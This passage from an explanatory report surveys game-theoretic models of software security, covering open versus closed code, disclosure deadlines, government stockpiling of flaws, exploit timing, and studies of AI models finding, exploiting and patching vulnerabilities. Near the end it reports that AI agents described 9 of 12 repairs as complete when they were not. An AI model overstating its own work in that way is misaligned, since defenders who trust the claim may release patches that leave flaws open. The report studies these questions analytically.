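| 0.5 | 2.82 | 1.97 | 17% | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 2.30 | 58% | 3.71 | 4.99 |

When attacks are expensive, the defender spends mostly on testing and prevents them altogether. When attacks are cheap, the defender accepts that most will succeed and spends mainly on repair. In the last row, a defender who could pay only for testing would face the same 58% chance of a break-in, but attackers would stay inside more than twice as long on average.

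Majumdar and Chavan assume that a defender who finds a flaw before the attacker does fixes it immediately. They prove that repeated testing eventually blocks every attack in a fixed, finite set, provided that each remaining attack always has some minimum chance of being discovered and old repairs keep working. Both conditions are hard to meet for language models, since further training can undo earlier protection. If longer conversations or new tools keep adding possible attacks, the defender may eventually block each one but always have others left to block.

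## Who finds a vulnerability first

In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the attacker and defender search for the same flaws, and the attacker gets in only by finding one first. A software maker can influence who finds flaws first by publishing the software's design or keeping it secret. Publishing lets outside experts look for flaws and report them, but it lets attackers look too. In cryptography, a system is supposed to stay secure even when everyone knows its design, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 advice on military ciphers. That principle doesn't settle whether to publish the design of ordinary software, because nobody can write a large program without flaws.

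### Why openness might make no difference

Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under standard assumptions about testing, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. The argument starts from the observation that testers of large programs find the frequent failures first. After 10,000 hours of testing, they have removed most flaws that cause a failure every 100 hours, while flaws that cause one every million hours are too rare to add much risk. Most of the remaining risk comes from flaws that cause a failure about once in 10,000 hours. After *t* hours of testing, the failure rate is therefore about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. If *K* is 1, a program tested for 10,000 hours runs for about another 10,000 hours before the next failure.

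Suppose that finding any flaw takes five times as long without the source code. If the code is public and testers spend 10,000 hours on it, an attacker then needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw they missed. If the code is secret, the same 10,000 hours of testing achieve only as much as 2,000 hours with the code, so an attacker who had the code would need only about 2,000 hours. But the attacker doesn't have it either and works five times as slowly, so the two effects cancel out and the search again takes about 10,000 hours.

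Secrecy would still help a maker whose own testers can read the code while attackers can't, but Anderson argues that outside testing soon outweighs inside testing. Suppose 24 employees each test the program for 2,000 hours with the code, and 20,000 customers then each use a trial version for 500 hours without it. An hour of testing with the code counts as five without it, so the employees' 48,000 hours count as 240,000, while the customers contribute 10 million. An attacker would then need 10.24 million hours to find the next flaw, about 2% more than the 10.05 million needed if everyone had had the code.

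Attackers and defenders who get equal help in finding flaws can still have unequal odds of success. In one of Anderson's examples, a program has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who can use any flaw finds one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, but the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is only one in 1,000.

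### What breaks the tie

The equivalence of open and closed systems assumes a program with many independent flaws, testers who find them at random and a maker who fixes each one immediately. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, lists ways real software departs from these conditions, some of which favour keeping the code secret. For example, when a researcher publishes a new type of attack, an attacker can quickly search public code for places where it works, but has to build tests to try it on a closed program.

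Other departures favour openness. Programmers may write more carefully if they expect others to read their code, which lowers *K*. Users of open software may also report problems more usefully. Anderson observed that Windows and Linux each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and so should have had far more testing and far fewer flaws. This suggests that better code or better reports made up the difference for Linux.

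Flaws can also be related, so finding one leads to others. Banks used specialised processors to protect cash-machine PINs for some 20 years, and no attacks were published in that time because few people outside the industry studied the processors. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

### Hackers who choose their targets

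In Anderson's model, testers and attackers keep searching however hard the search becomes. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) instead lets each hacker choose one system to examine, or none. Good hackers report flaws so that the maker can repair them, while bad hackers exploit or sell them. Examining a closed system has a cost, while examining an open one is free. A hacker's chance of finding a flaw first is their share of the total skill applied to that system, much like the share of effort in contest models of security spending. Good and bad hackers are equally skilled, but a flaw is usually worth more to a bad one, because ransoms and stolen data pay better than rewards for reporting.

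Suppose 100 equally skilled hackers, 20 of them bad, each examine one of two systems, one open and one closed. Finding a flaw first is worth 40 to eight of the bad hackers and eight of the good ones, and 10 to everyone else. Examining the closed system costs 1. If the 16 most motivated hackers examine it, each has a one in 16 chance of finding the flaw first and expects 40/16 − 1 = 1.5. Any of them who switched to the open system would compete with the 84 others there and expect less than 0.5. The other hackers stay in the open system because any one of them who switched to the closed one would expect 10/17 − 1, a loss. Half of the hackers examining the closed system are bad, compared with 12 of the 84 examining the open one.

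Crowding limits how many people examine each system, because each newcomer reduces everyone else's chance of finding the flaw first. The people who still enter despite the cost are those who expect to gain most, and they include a larger share of the bad hackers than of the good ones. The table shows how the results change in the same example with different costs and ten times as many hackers of each kind.

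| Hackers | Cost of examining open system | Cost of examining closed system | Chance that a bad hacker finds the flaw first: open | Chance that a bad hacker finds the flaw first: closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 14% | 50% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 14% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 19% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

In Park and Park's full model, people differ in skill and motivation, and there can be many systems of different value. They prove that in any equilibrium where someone examines a closed system, bad hackers account for more than their population share of the value found in closed systems, and less than that share in open ones. The result is stronger if there are enough hackers and very high motivation is rarer among good hackers than among bad ones. A good hacker is then more likely to find the flaw first in any open system than in any closed one, and a bad hacker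 is less likely to.

The number of hackers matters because a closed system that nobody examines is safe. If an average of one hacker examines a system, there is a 37% chance that nobody does, and with an average of five the chance falls to 0.7%. If 20% of hackers are bad, Park and Park calculate that between 6 and about 4,300 hackers are enough to make an open system safer than a closed one, depending on the other inputs. The highest figure applies when good hackers are almost as motivated as bad ones, closed systems are hard to examine and skill varies widely. These figures are cautious upper limits, and the true numbers may be much lower.

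The proof also requires that some good hackers, however few, can examine open systems at no cost. Park and Park justify this by noting that people often come across flaws by accident. Otherwise, as the last row of the table shows, even a small cost can drive the 840 less motivated hackers out of the open system, because the crowd leaves each of them too little chance of success. Only the most motivated remain in either system, and half of them are bad. Park and Park argue, without proving it, that open systems would still be safer with realistic numbers of hackers, since a small cost would hardly change who examines what.

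Park and Park's idea of openness includes published code, promises not to sue researchers, and payments for reports, all of which lower the cost of examining a product. In the second row of the table, cutting that cost to 0.1 brings 22 less-motivated hackers to the closed system, most of them good. AI tools that make closed programs easier to analyse could have the same effect. Park and Park also consider other effects of AI, such as makers falling behind on repairs. Good hackers would then gain less from reporting flaws, which would make closed systems look worse by comparison. The model covers only discovery, not whether the maker repairs a reported flaw before someone exploits it.

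Park and Park describe their model as the first rigorous one of security by obscurity, the practice of relying on a hidden design. Anderson had published a mathematical treatment of the subject 24 years earlier, which they do not cite, though they cite two of Anderson's other papers. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, had also applied game theory to the subject and reached a more favourable view of secrecy. Pavlovic argues that real attackers, unlike cryptography's worst-case attacker, have limited ability to devise attacks, so a defender can gain by studying its attackers and making its own programs hard to understand.

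Neither earlier work lets hackers choose between open and closed systems, so Park and Park were probably the first to model that choice. Their result also fits within Anderson's, as another reason open and closed systems may not be equally secure. Anderson assumes that secrecy slows both sides by the same factor, whereas in Park and Park's model it drives away more of the good hackers than the bad ones.

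### A supply that runs out and one that refills

Finding flaws first helps defenders most if a program can run out of them. Suppose it has 1,000 flaws, its makers add no more, and defenders find and fix 10% of those left each year. They fix 100 in the first year and 90 in the second, and about 590 remain after five years. If they find and fix 20% a year instead, about 328 remain.

Most software keeps changing, however. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a pool of hidden flaws that shrinks as people find and remove them and grows as new code adds more. If the program above gains 100 new flaws a year, finding 10% a year keeps the pool at 1,000. Doubling the discovery rate produces 200 finds in the first year and 180 in the second, but the number gradually falls back to 100 as the pool shrinks to 500. In the long run, doubling the discovery rate therefore halves the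 number of hidden flaws and the average time each one stays hidden, but it doesn't change how many need repair each year, which depends on how fast programmers add them.

The temporary surge can still overwhelm the people making repairs. If they can fix 120 flaws a year, they easily keep up before the change. After it, the backlog grows for eight years to about 256 known but unrepaired flaws, then takes many more years to clear. If programmers added more than 120 flaws a year, the backlog would never stop growing.

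Faghani simulated 260 connected systems in which a backlog of unrepaired vulnerabilities makes break-ins more likely and helps them spread. According to the paper's abstract, dividing up a network can limit the spread better than faster repair if a few machines have most of the connections. But in the results for such a network, with discovery running at eight times its normal speed, faster repair reduced risk more. Doubling repair capacity reduced the measure of risk to 0.66, while weakening the links between systems by 60% left it at 0.83. Doing both reduced it to 0.62. The inputs are illustrative and don't come from a real company.

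### The slower of discovery and patching

Attackers exploit flaws that are still waiting to be repaired. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this by combining a queue of unrepaired flaws with a branching process, in which each member of a population can bring in others. In the model, once attackers start to target a flaw, each attacker attracts more until it has used its exploit and moves on.

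Suppose new flaws appear at a rate of 8 a month. The defender discovers each one at a rate of 0.5 a month, so discovery takes two months on average. The defender can patch 10 flaws a month, 2 more than appear, so by a standard queueing result a discovered flaw spends an average of half a month waiting for and receiving its patch. Each attacker attracts 1.3 others a month and leaves at a rate of 1 a month, so the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.3 a month. If new attackers also arrive independently at a rate of 0.1 a month, attackers exploit each flaw an average of 1.3 times before it is patched.

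Doubling the patching rate to 20 a month reduces the average only to 1.0, because flaws still stay hidden for two months. Doubling the discovery rate instead reduces it to 0.26. If discovery and patching share a budget, and a unit of either rate costs the same, Cosandal and colleagues prove that the budget is best split when the discovery rate equals the spare patching rate. Here both rates would be 1.25 a month, which reduces the average to 0.28 at no extra cost.

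If the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.5 a month or more, the average number of exploits per flaw is infinite, however fast the defender can patch. This is because the chance that a flaw is still hidden shrinks at the discovery rate, which is 0.5 a month. The few flaws that stay hidden for very long then attract enough attackers to make the average infinite, although each flaw is exploited only a finite number of times. The average is finite only if the attacker growth rate is below both the discovery rate and the spare patching rate.

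Cosandal and colleagues also show that equal improvements from AI can leave the defender worse off. Suppose AI doubles the rates of discovery, patching and attackers attracting others in the example, but attackers still leave at the same rate. Attacker growth rises from 0.3 to 1.6 a month, while the discovery rate rises only to 1. The average becomes infinite, even though patching has plenty of spare capacity.

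The threshold depends on attackers multiplying without limit. In a second version of the model, interest in a flaw fades and growth eventually stops. The model also assumes that the time to discovery doesn't depend on how many attackers are using the flaw. In practice, a wave of break-ins may alert the defender, which would prevent the long delays that make the average infinite.

### The Linux kernel in 2026

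Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, measured repairs in the public history of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel project recorded about 3,000 security fixes a year in 2024 and 2025, and 8,283 in the first eleven months of 2026. Fixes to old flaws grew fastest. About a quarter of the flaws fixed in 2026 were more than ten years old, up from about 16%. Anthropic's Claude Fable models collected and analysed the data and wrote almost all the paper's text under Beale's direction, and models from two other companies reviewed drafts.

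Beale compared the number of fixes that code received with the number normal for its age, to separate faster discovery from growth in the amount of code. The rate for code more than six months old stayed close to normal from 2018 to 2025, then rose to 3.9 times normal in the third quarter of 2026. Part of the rise comes from developers more often labelling which earlier change a fix repairs. Correcting for this and using the previous year as the baseline lowers the figure to about 3.0.

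These counts cover only completed fixes, not attacks, flaws that bad hackers found and kept to themselves, or reports still waiting. They do show good hackers arriving in large numbers. People who had never contributed to the kernel wrote 258 fixes to older code in the last quarter of 2025 and 3,149 in the third quarter of 2026. Contributors declared help from AI on about 30% of the fixes to older code that quarter, and the project's maintainers said that actual use was far more widespread. This is roughly what Park and Park's model predicts when an open system becomes easier to examine. But the age of the flaws also shows that a serious flaw can remain in public code for a decade before anyone reports it.

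The kernel's history before 2026 fits Anderson's *K*/*t* rule well. In 2025, fixes one to three years old needed further repair at a rate of 9.7 per 1,000 a year. Fixes three to five years old, about twice the age, needed it at about half that rate, 4.8 per 1,000.

The same rule may explain why the surge was largest in old code. Between April and September 2026, ordinary code one to four years old received 2.5 to 3 times its normal number of fixes, and code five to ten years old received roughly 4 to 6 times. If everyone's search had become six times faster at the start of 2026, then half a year later, code that was two years old at the start would have had the equivalent of five years of searching, and eight-year-old code would have had eleven. By Anderson's rule, the younger code would then yield flaws at 3 times its normal rate and the older code at 4.6 times, because the extra searching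 uses up the easily found flaws in young code sooner. Beale suggests a different explanation, that the new tools are especially good at finding flaws that were hard to find before.

This calculation implies that the surge would fade if the speed of searching stopped rising. Beale found no sign of a peak in code of any age. Three curves fit the 2026 data equally well, but they project rates of about 5, 8 and 25 times normal by the end of 2027.

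Fixes also contain flaws. Beale estimates that a kernel fix historically led to an average of 0.09 further fixes within five years, and that this would rise to 0.17 if discovery stayed at three times its normal rate. Repairs would create more repairs without end only if discovery reached 20 to 25 times normal, but the repair queue would become a problem at much lower rates. At three times the normal rate, total demand for repairs is about 2.5 times its old level. If maintainers had been busy 30% of the time, they would now be busy 75% of the time, and in a simple queue the average wait would be seven times as long. Nobody has measured how busy they are, but the share of older-code fixes with a recorded test fell from 12% to 7% in a year.

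Beale cites a companion paper, *AI Pushes Cybersecurity Towards Verified Systems*, for the broader claim that AI destabilises the contest between attackers and defenders, and that faster patching alone therefore can't restore security. In November 2026 Beale listed that paper as still in preparation. The claim can't be tested with the kernel data, because they don't show what attackers did.

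## The race to disclose, patch or exploit

A security researcher who finds a flaw first can report it privately to the software's maker or publish the details immediately. A criminal or intelligence agency that finds it first can keep it secret and use it in an attack, now or later. The maker decides how fast to write a patch, but attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was.

### A deadline for the maker

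Researchers who report a flaw privately usually give the software's maker a fixed time to release a patch before they publish. The norm is 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension, according to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026).

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled how long a software maker should have to patch a flaw before it is made public. In their model, a body acting in the public interest sets the deadline, and the maker then decides when to release its patch. The maker pays the full cost of working quickly but bears only part of the harm to its customers, so it typically takes longer than is best for society as a whole.

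A simplified version shows how the deadline works. Suppose writing a patch in *t* days costs the maker 3,600/*t*, so a 60-day patch costs 60 and a 30-day patch costs 120. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who find it themselves cause losses of 1 a day. Once the flaw is public, attacks cause losses of 16 a day until the patch is ready. The maker bears a quarter of these losses and its customers the rest.

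| Deadline | Patch ready after | Cost of patch | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| 90 days | 90 days | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| 60 days | 60 days | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 20 days | 30 days | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Immediate publication | 30 days | 120 | 480 | 600 |

Without a deadline, each day of delay costs the software maker only 0.25, so it takes 120 days to release a patch. After publication, each day of delay costs it 4, which is enough to make it meet any deadline of 30 days or more. A deadline under 30 days doesn't speed up the patch and only exposes customers for longer. Keeping the flaw secret therefore makes the patch too slow, while publishing it immediately gives attackers a month in which nobody has a patch.

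In this example the maker releases its patch on the day of the deadline. Arora, Telang and Xu find that this happens in some cases. They also show that a longer deadline doesn't always lead to a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the faulty feature, the best deadline is shorter. This can raise the total cost to society, because the users who can't protect themselves are worse off.

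The best deadline also depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves. If attacks on the secret flaw caused losses of 4 a day instead of 1, the best deadline in the example would fall from 60 days to 30.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) models a hacker who decides whether to search for zero-days and users who decide whether an update is worth installing. Disclosing a flaw by releasing an update can be the best policy only if searching takes the hacker little effort. If searching is hard, the update points the hacker to a flaw they might never have found.

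AI makes it easier to search for flaws, which strengthens the case for disclosure in Canann's model. But it also shortens the time users have to install a patch. In idw's *Running with the Red Queen* (2026), a press release about the research by Landolt and colleagues, Landolt cites figures from the website Zero Day Clock. The site at one point listed the time from a flaw's disclosure to an attack as 2.3 years in 2018 and about 10 hours in 2026.

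### Governments that keep flaws secret

Some governments defend their own country's computers and attack those of others. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models two rival countries that use the same software. A country that finds a flaw can report it to the maker, which protects both countries, or stockpile it for a future attack. It doesn't know whether its rival has already found the same flaw.

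If only one country has the flaw, that country gains 1 and its rival loses 1. If both have it, these effects cancel out. Each country also loses something while the flaw is unreported, because criminals may use it. Suppose this loss is 0.2, each country is equally likely to find the flaw first, and the other then has an even chance of finding it too. A country that stockpiles while its rival reports is the sole holder a quarter of the time, so its average gain is 0.25 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.2.

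| | Country B reports | Country B stockpiles |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A reports** | A 0, B 0 | A −0.3, B +0.2 |
| **Country A stockpiles** | A +0.2, B −0.3 | A −0.2, B −0.2 |

Each country does better by stockpiling, whatever the other does, so both end up with −0.2 when they could have had 0. If the social cost is more than a third, one country reports and the other stockpiles. Both reporting can be an equilibrium only if the social cost is as large as the gain from being the sole holder. If its rival always reports, a country knows that the rival hasn't found an unpatched flaw, so it can safely keep it.

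If one country is less skilled at finding flaws, it is the first to report them as the social cost rises, because it is less likely to be the only one that knows about a flaw. If country A is twice as likely as country B to find each flaw, country B reports once the social cost passes 0.2.

The chance of rediscovery matters even more. In the example, both countries stockpile until the social cost reaches 0.82 if the chance of rediscovery is 10%, but only until it reaches about 0.05 if the chance is 90%. Moore and colleagues cite a study by Andy Ozment in which about 8% of Microsoft flaws reported between 2002 and 2004 were found again before they became public. If AI tools lead many people to the same flaws, governments have less to gain from hiding them.

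In a second game, the country that strikes first with a flaw gains 1 and the other loses 1. Again, it is never an equilibrium for both countries to report. A country that would win the race to strike more than half the time always attacks, however unskilled it is at finding flaws. If the countries are equally skilled, one reports only if it would win that race less than a quarter of the time.

In both games, reporting a flaw leads to an immediate patch on every machine, and a country that reports a flaw can no longer use it to attack. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is unrealistic. They defend the second by arguing that the software's maker would release the patch to both sides.

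### When to use a secret exploit

A country that keeps an exploit has to decide when to use it. An attack may reveal the flaw, but waiting gives others time to find and fix it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) gives a formula for this decision with two main inputs. *Persistence* is the chance that the exploit will still work next year if its owner doesn't use it, and *stealth* is the chance that it will still work if its owner does.

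The owner knows what is at stake this year, but only how likely various stakes are in later years. Its best policy is to use the exploit whenever the stakes reach some threshold. Write *u* for the chance that they do so in a given year, *G* for the average gain when they do, *P* for persistence, *S* for stealth and *w* for the value today of 1 next year. The value of the exploit is then

*V* = *u*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *u*)*wPV*.

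The first part covers years in which the owner uses the exploit and the second covers years in which it waits. Solving for *V* gives

*V* = *uG* ÷ [1 − *wP* + *uw*(*P* − *S*)].

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set each year by rolling a die. If *w* is 0.9, *P* is 0.8 and *S* is 0.4, the exploit is worth 3.5/0.64 = 5.47 when it is always used. Using it only on a 3 or higher gives the best result, 3/0.52 = 5.77. Waiting for a 6 gives 2.94.

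High persistence makes waiting more attractive, and high stealth makes it less so. If both are 0.8, the exploit is as likely to survive being used as being held back, so the owner should use it every year. Waiting is also more worthwhile when the stakes are occasionally enormous. If the six sides of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner in the first example should wait for one of the top three results instead of the top four.

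A faster search for flaws lowers persistence. If *P* falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and *S* from 0.4 to 0.2, the best policy in the original example is to use the exploit immediately, whatever the stakes. The wave of repairs to the Linux kernel in 2026 may therefore have given owners of secret exploits a reason to use them before somebody fixed the flaws. A period without attacks doesn't show that defenders are safe, since an attacker with a persistent exploit may be waiting for a crisis.

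Axelrod and Iliev apply the formula to Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days, any of which someone might have fixed, so its persistence was probably low. It was also well hidden and went undetected for 17 months. The formula favours early use in these conditions, and Axelrod and Iliev think Stuxnet was used early. But they estimated its persistence and stealth after the event, without assigning numbers, so the case illustrates the formula but does not test it.

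A commentator on the University of Kent's blog objected that the formula requires users to guess some probabilities and measure things that nobody can measure, including the effect of an attack. The defender also makes no choices in the model. Axelrod and Iliev themselves suggest extending the model to a game in which both sides can attack.

### Attacks that opponents can copy

Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2017), in *How Shall We Play a Game?*, model two players who can each attack and defend over many rounds. A player who uses an exploit risks having the victim record the attack and send it back. Releasing a patch carries a similar risk, because an opponent can compare the old and new versions of the software, find what changed and build an exploit for machines that don't yet have the patch.

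Suppose country A has an exploit it can use against country B. In each round that A attacks, it gains 4 and B loses 4. Each attack gives B a 30% chance of copying the exploit. B can then attack A in every later round, and it gains 6 each time because A depends more on the software. Neither country can patch the flaw, and B can't find it by itself.

An attack in the last round carries no risk and is worth 4. With two rounds left, attacking in both is worth 4 − 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 6.2, since there is a 30% chance that B copies the exploit and A loses a net 2 in the second round. With four rounds left, attacking immediately is worth about 7.2. With five left, it is worth only 6.6, so A should wait one round. If B copied 80% of attacks, A should wait until the last round, but in a conflict with no known end A would have no risk-free round to wait for.

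Neither player knows whether the other has found the flaw, which would normally make the game extremely hard to solve, as it does with partly hidden intrusions on a network. Bao and colleagues simplify the game by assuming that each side's skill at finding flaws is public. If a country has a 10% chance of finding a flaw in each round, its opponent can calculate that the country has a 41% chance of having found it after five rounds. The program treats these probabilities as part of the state of the game and works backwards from the last round, as in the example.

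Once a player releases a patch, its opponent should attack as soon as it has an exploit. The player who released the patch already knows about the flaw, so attacking doesn't reveal it. The damage depends on how fast one side installs the patch and the other builds an exploit. Suppose A patches a quarter of its machines each round and would lose 6 per round if all of them were attacked. If B takes two rounds to build an exploit from the patch, it can attack half of the machines in one round and a quarter in the next, so A loses 4.5 in total. If B can build the exploit immediately, A loses 15.

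These additions change some of Moore and colleagues' results. A player may do best to release a patch and then attack opponents who haven't installed it. Bao and colleagues also give an example in which the best strategy for both players is to disclose the flaw. A player can deter an attack only if it is fast at both copying exploits and patching.

Bao and colleagues applied the model to the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Fully automated systems found flaws, attacked one another and repaired their own software. They calculate that the team Shellphish, which came third, would have finished higher with the strategy from their model.

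The contest suits the model unusually well because it had rounds, a known end and a score, none of which governments have. The calculation is also based on a finished contest, so it can't show how rivals would have responded if Shellphish had played differently. Shoshitaishvili was a member of Shellphish.

### Early access to a new AI model

If attackers and defenders use the same AI model to find flaws, the company that releases the model affects how fast both sides work. In the Stackelberg game of Landolt and colleagues, an AI laboratory is the leader and can release a new model to everyone at once, give defenders a head start of a chosen number of weeks, or withhold the model from both sides. Attackers and defenders then race to exploit or patch up to three flaws over 48 weekly rounds.

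Each week, the attacker and the defender both attempt one step on one flaw. The attacker has to discover the flaw and build an exploit, which it can then use every week. The defender has to discover the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. Every week after that, another 11% of machines install the patch, so full protection takes about nine weeks. The attacker can also build its exploit from the released patch. The race is a zero-sum game in which the defender loses 1 unit of payoff for each week of attack when no machines are patched.

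An AI model determines each side's chance of completing each step in a given week. A step with a 25% weekly chance takes four weeks on average. The table adds up these averages for a single flaw, using estimates from Landolt and colleagues. It leaves out the option of working from the patch.

| AI model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender releases a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both use GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
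| Both use o4-mini | 23 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Both use Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Both use Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both use Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Attacker uses Opus 4.6, defender uses Mythos Preview | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

Landolt and colleagues write that the attacker finishes before the defender because it has fewer steps to complete. But in their own estimates for the two oldest models, the defender finishes first, although the attacker still has its exploit before every machine has the patch. The attacker gets ahead with the newer models partly because the models' ability to build exploits improved faster than their ability to write and test patches.

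When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare, which is the negative of the damage it suffers plus a small penalty for each action, barely improves, from −13.79 to −13.22. Flaws get patched sooner, but attacks also start sooner, and machines install patches no faster. Landolt and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run just to stay in the same place.

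If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rises to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26. Withholding the new model from both sides does not give the defender this advantage.

The laboratory's payoff is the defender's welfare minus 0.05 for each week that it keeps the model from the public. Landolt and colleagues solve the race for every possible head start and choose the one with the highest payoff, which is 24 weeks for Mythos Preview and two flaws. Compared with immediate release, this head start raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 and reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Subtracting 1.2 for the delay leaves the laboratory's payoff 2.28 higher.

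The 24-week figure depends heavily on the model's inputs. No public data exist on what a delay costs a laboratory, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of costs and chose 0.05 from the part where the laboratory faces a real trade-off. At that cost, the best head start is 12 weeks for one flaw and 24 for two, and real software has far more. They call the conversion from rounds to weeks approximate and say the model doesn't give a precise duration.

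Landolt and colleagues also used language models to estimate the chances of success. They instructed five copies of GPT-5.1 to act as different kinds of security expert and convert benchmark results into weekly rates. They then varied the rates to reflect how much the five disagreed. Across four successive releases, a head start for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the variations. The result therefore doesn't depend on exact rates, but the test can't reveal errors that the five may share as copies of one model.

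The rates of writing and testing patches matter most to the defender. How easily the attacker can work backwards from a patch matters least, because the attacker can build an exploit about as quickly from a vulnerability it discovers itself.

Some other assumptions favour the defender, who can see exactly how far the attacker has got. Others exaggerate the harm, since the attacker wants only to cause damage and spends nothing on its attacks. The game also has just one laboratory. If a rival released an equally capable model ten weeks into the head start, the defender's advantage would end then, and the first laboratory would have less reason to wait.

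### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding unknown flaws, according to idw. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected partners early access so they could look for flaws in their software. Mozilla reported using the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6, according to Landolt and colleagues.

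This resembles the head start in the game-theoretic model, but Glasswing gave access only to selected partners, whereas the game has a single defender who represents everyone. A browser maker can protect all its users by patching one program. A company outside the programme that writes its own software does not get this early access, and it faces the same attackers when the AI model or a similar one becomes public.

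Glasswing began before Landolt and colleagues published their paper in July 2026, so the paper did not predict it. The 271 repairs show that defenders can use early access productively. The model calculates how many attacks are prevented, but nobody has measured how many these repairs prevented.

### How well AI agents attack and repair

The 24 weeks are based on estimates that AI models are more likely to write a patch in a given week than to build an exploit. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested both skills directly in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* Landolt and Mario Fritz worked on both that paper and *The Oracle's Gambit*.

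The experiment used five software environments containing flaws with no published exploit or fix, so the agents couldn't look up the answer. Four contained flaws that the researchers had investigated, and the fifth was a specially built version of a protocol. Seven combinations of AI model and agent software tried to exploit each flaw and, separately, to repair it. A fixed program scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and a repair also had to keep the software working.

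| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored higher on attacks (0.60) than on repairs (0.22), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on repairs (0.23) than on attacks (0.13). The attack and repair scores use different criteria, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of advantage. The researchers also chose software they knew well rather than a random sample.

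GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs on 209 published flaws in how programs handle memory, while Opus 4.7 succeeded at 167 attacks and 120 repairs. The older GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at slightly more repairs (175) than attacks (161), though the difference could be due to chance. It completed almost as many repairs as GPT-5.5, so the difference came from its weaker attacks.

If agents are worse at repair than *The Oracle's Gambit* estimates, defenders with equal access would fall further behind attackers than the model calculates. However, the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the estimates cover single steps in a week, whereas Heldt and colleagues scored complete attempts with a three-hour limit.

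They also ran repeated contests in which a defending agent changed the code and an attacking agent then responded. The attacker could read the changes, as in the game of Bao and colleagues. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender submitted a change.

The 115 attacker wins may include rounds with no working repair to break, because the attacker also won if the defender's version failed to build or no longer did its job. Heldt and colleagues reviewed the patch in detail for only five of these rounds, so nobody knows how many wins came from broken repairs. The rounds weren't independent, because the same agents continued from one to the next. In one of the reviewed rounds, the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and later succeeded with another attack.

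A separate test gives clearer evidence that repairs can be incomplete. It covered 524 testing periods in which a defender had stopped the original exploit and the code then stayed the same. In 92 of them (18%), at least one other exploit still worked. Some periods covered unfinished work, so the rate for final patches may differ. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, by contrast, every patched machine is completely safe.

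Agents are also unreliable judges of their own repairs. In the five unpublished environments, 9 of the 12 repairs that agents described as complete received less than full marks. In the model, the chance of testing a patch successfully is one of the two rates that matter most to defenders. A defender who trusts an agent's claim that a repair is complete may release a patch that leaves the flaw open and shows attackers where to look.

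## Cryptographic protocols for self-interested parties

In most of the games so far, everyone on the defender's side wants the defence to work. Many cryptographic protocols instead serve people who need one another's help but could gain by cheating. Suppose two rival companies jointly pay a researcher to look for flaws in software they both use. Each wants to read the report and would prefer that the other didn't. The researcher encrypts the report and splits the key, so that neither can open it without the other's share.

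### Sharing a secret

In 1979, Adi Shamir published the standard way to split a key. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The dealer, who splits the secret, picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The three people's shares are the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Two points determine a line, so any two people can recover the 7. One point doesn't narrow down the secret, because lines from every possible starting height pass through it. If recovery should take three shares, the dealer uses a parabola.

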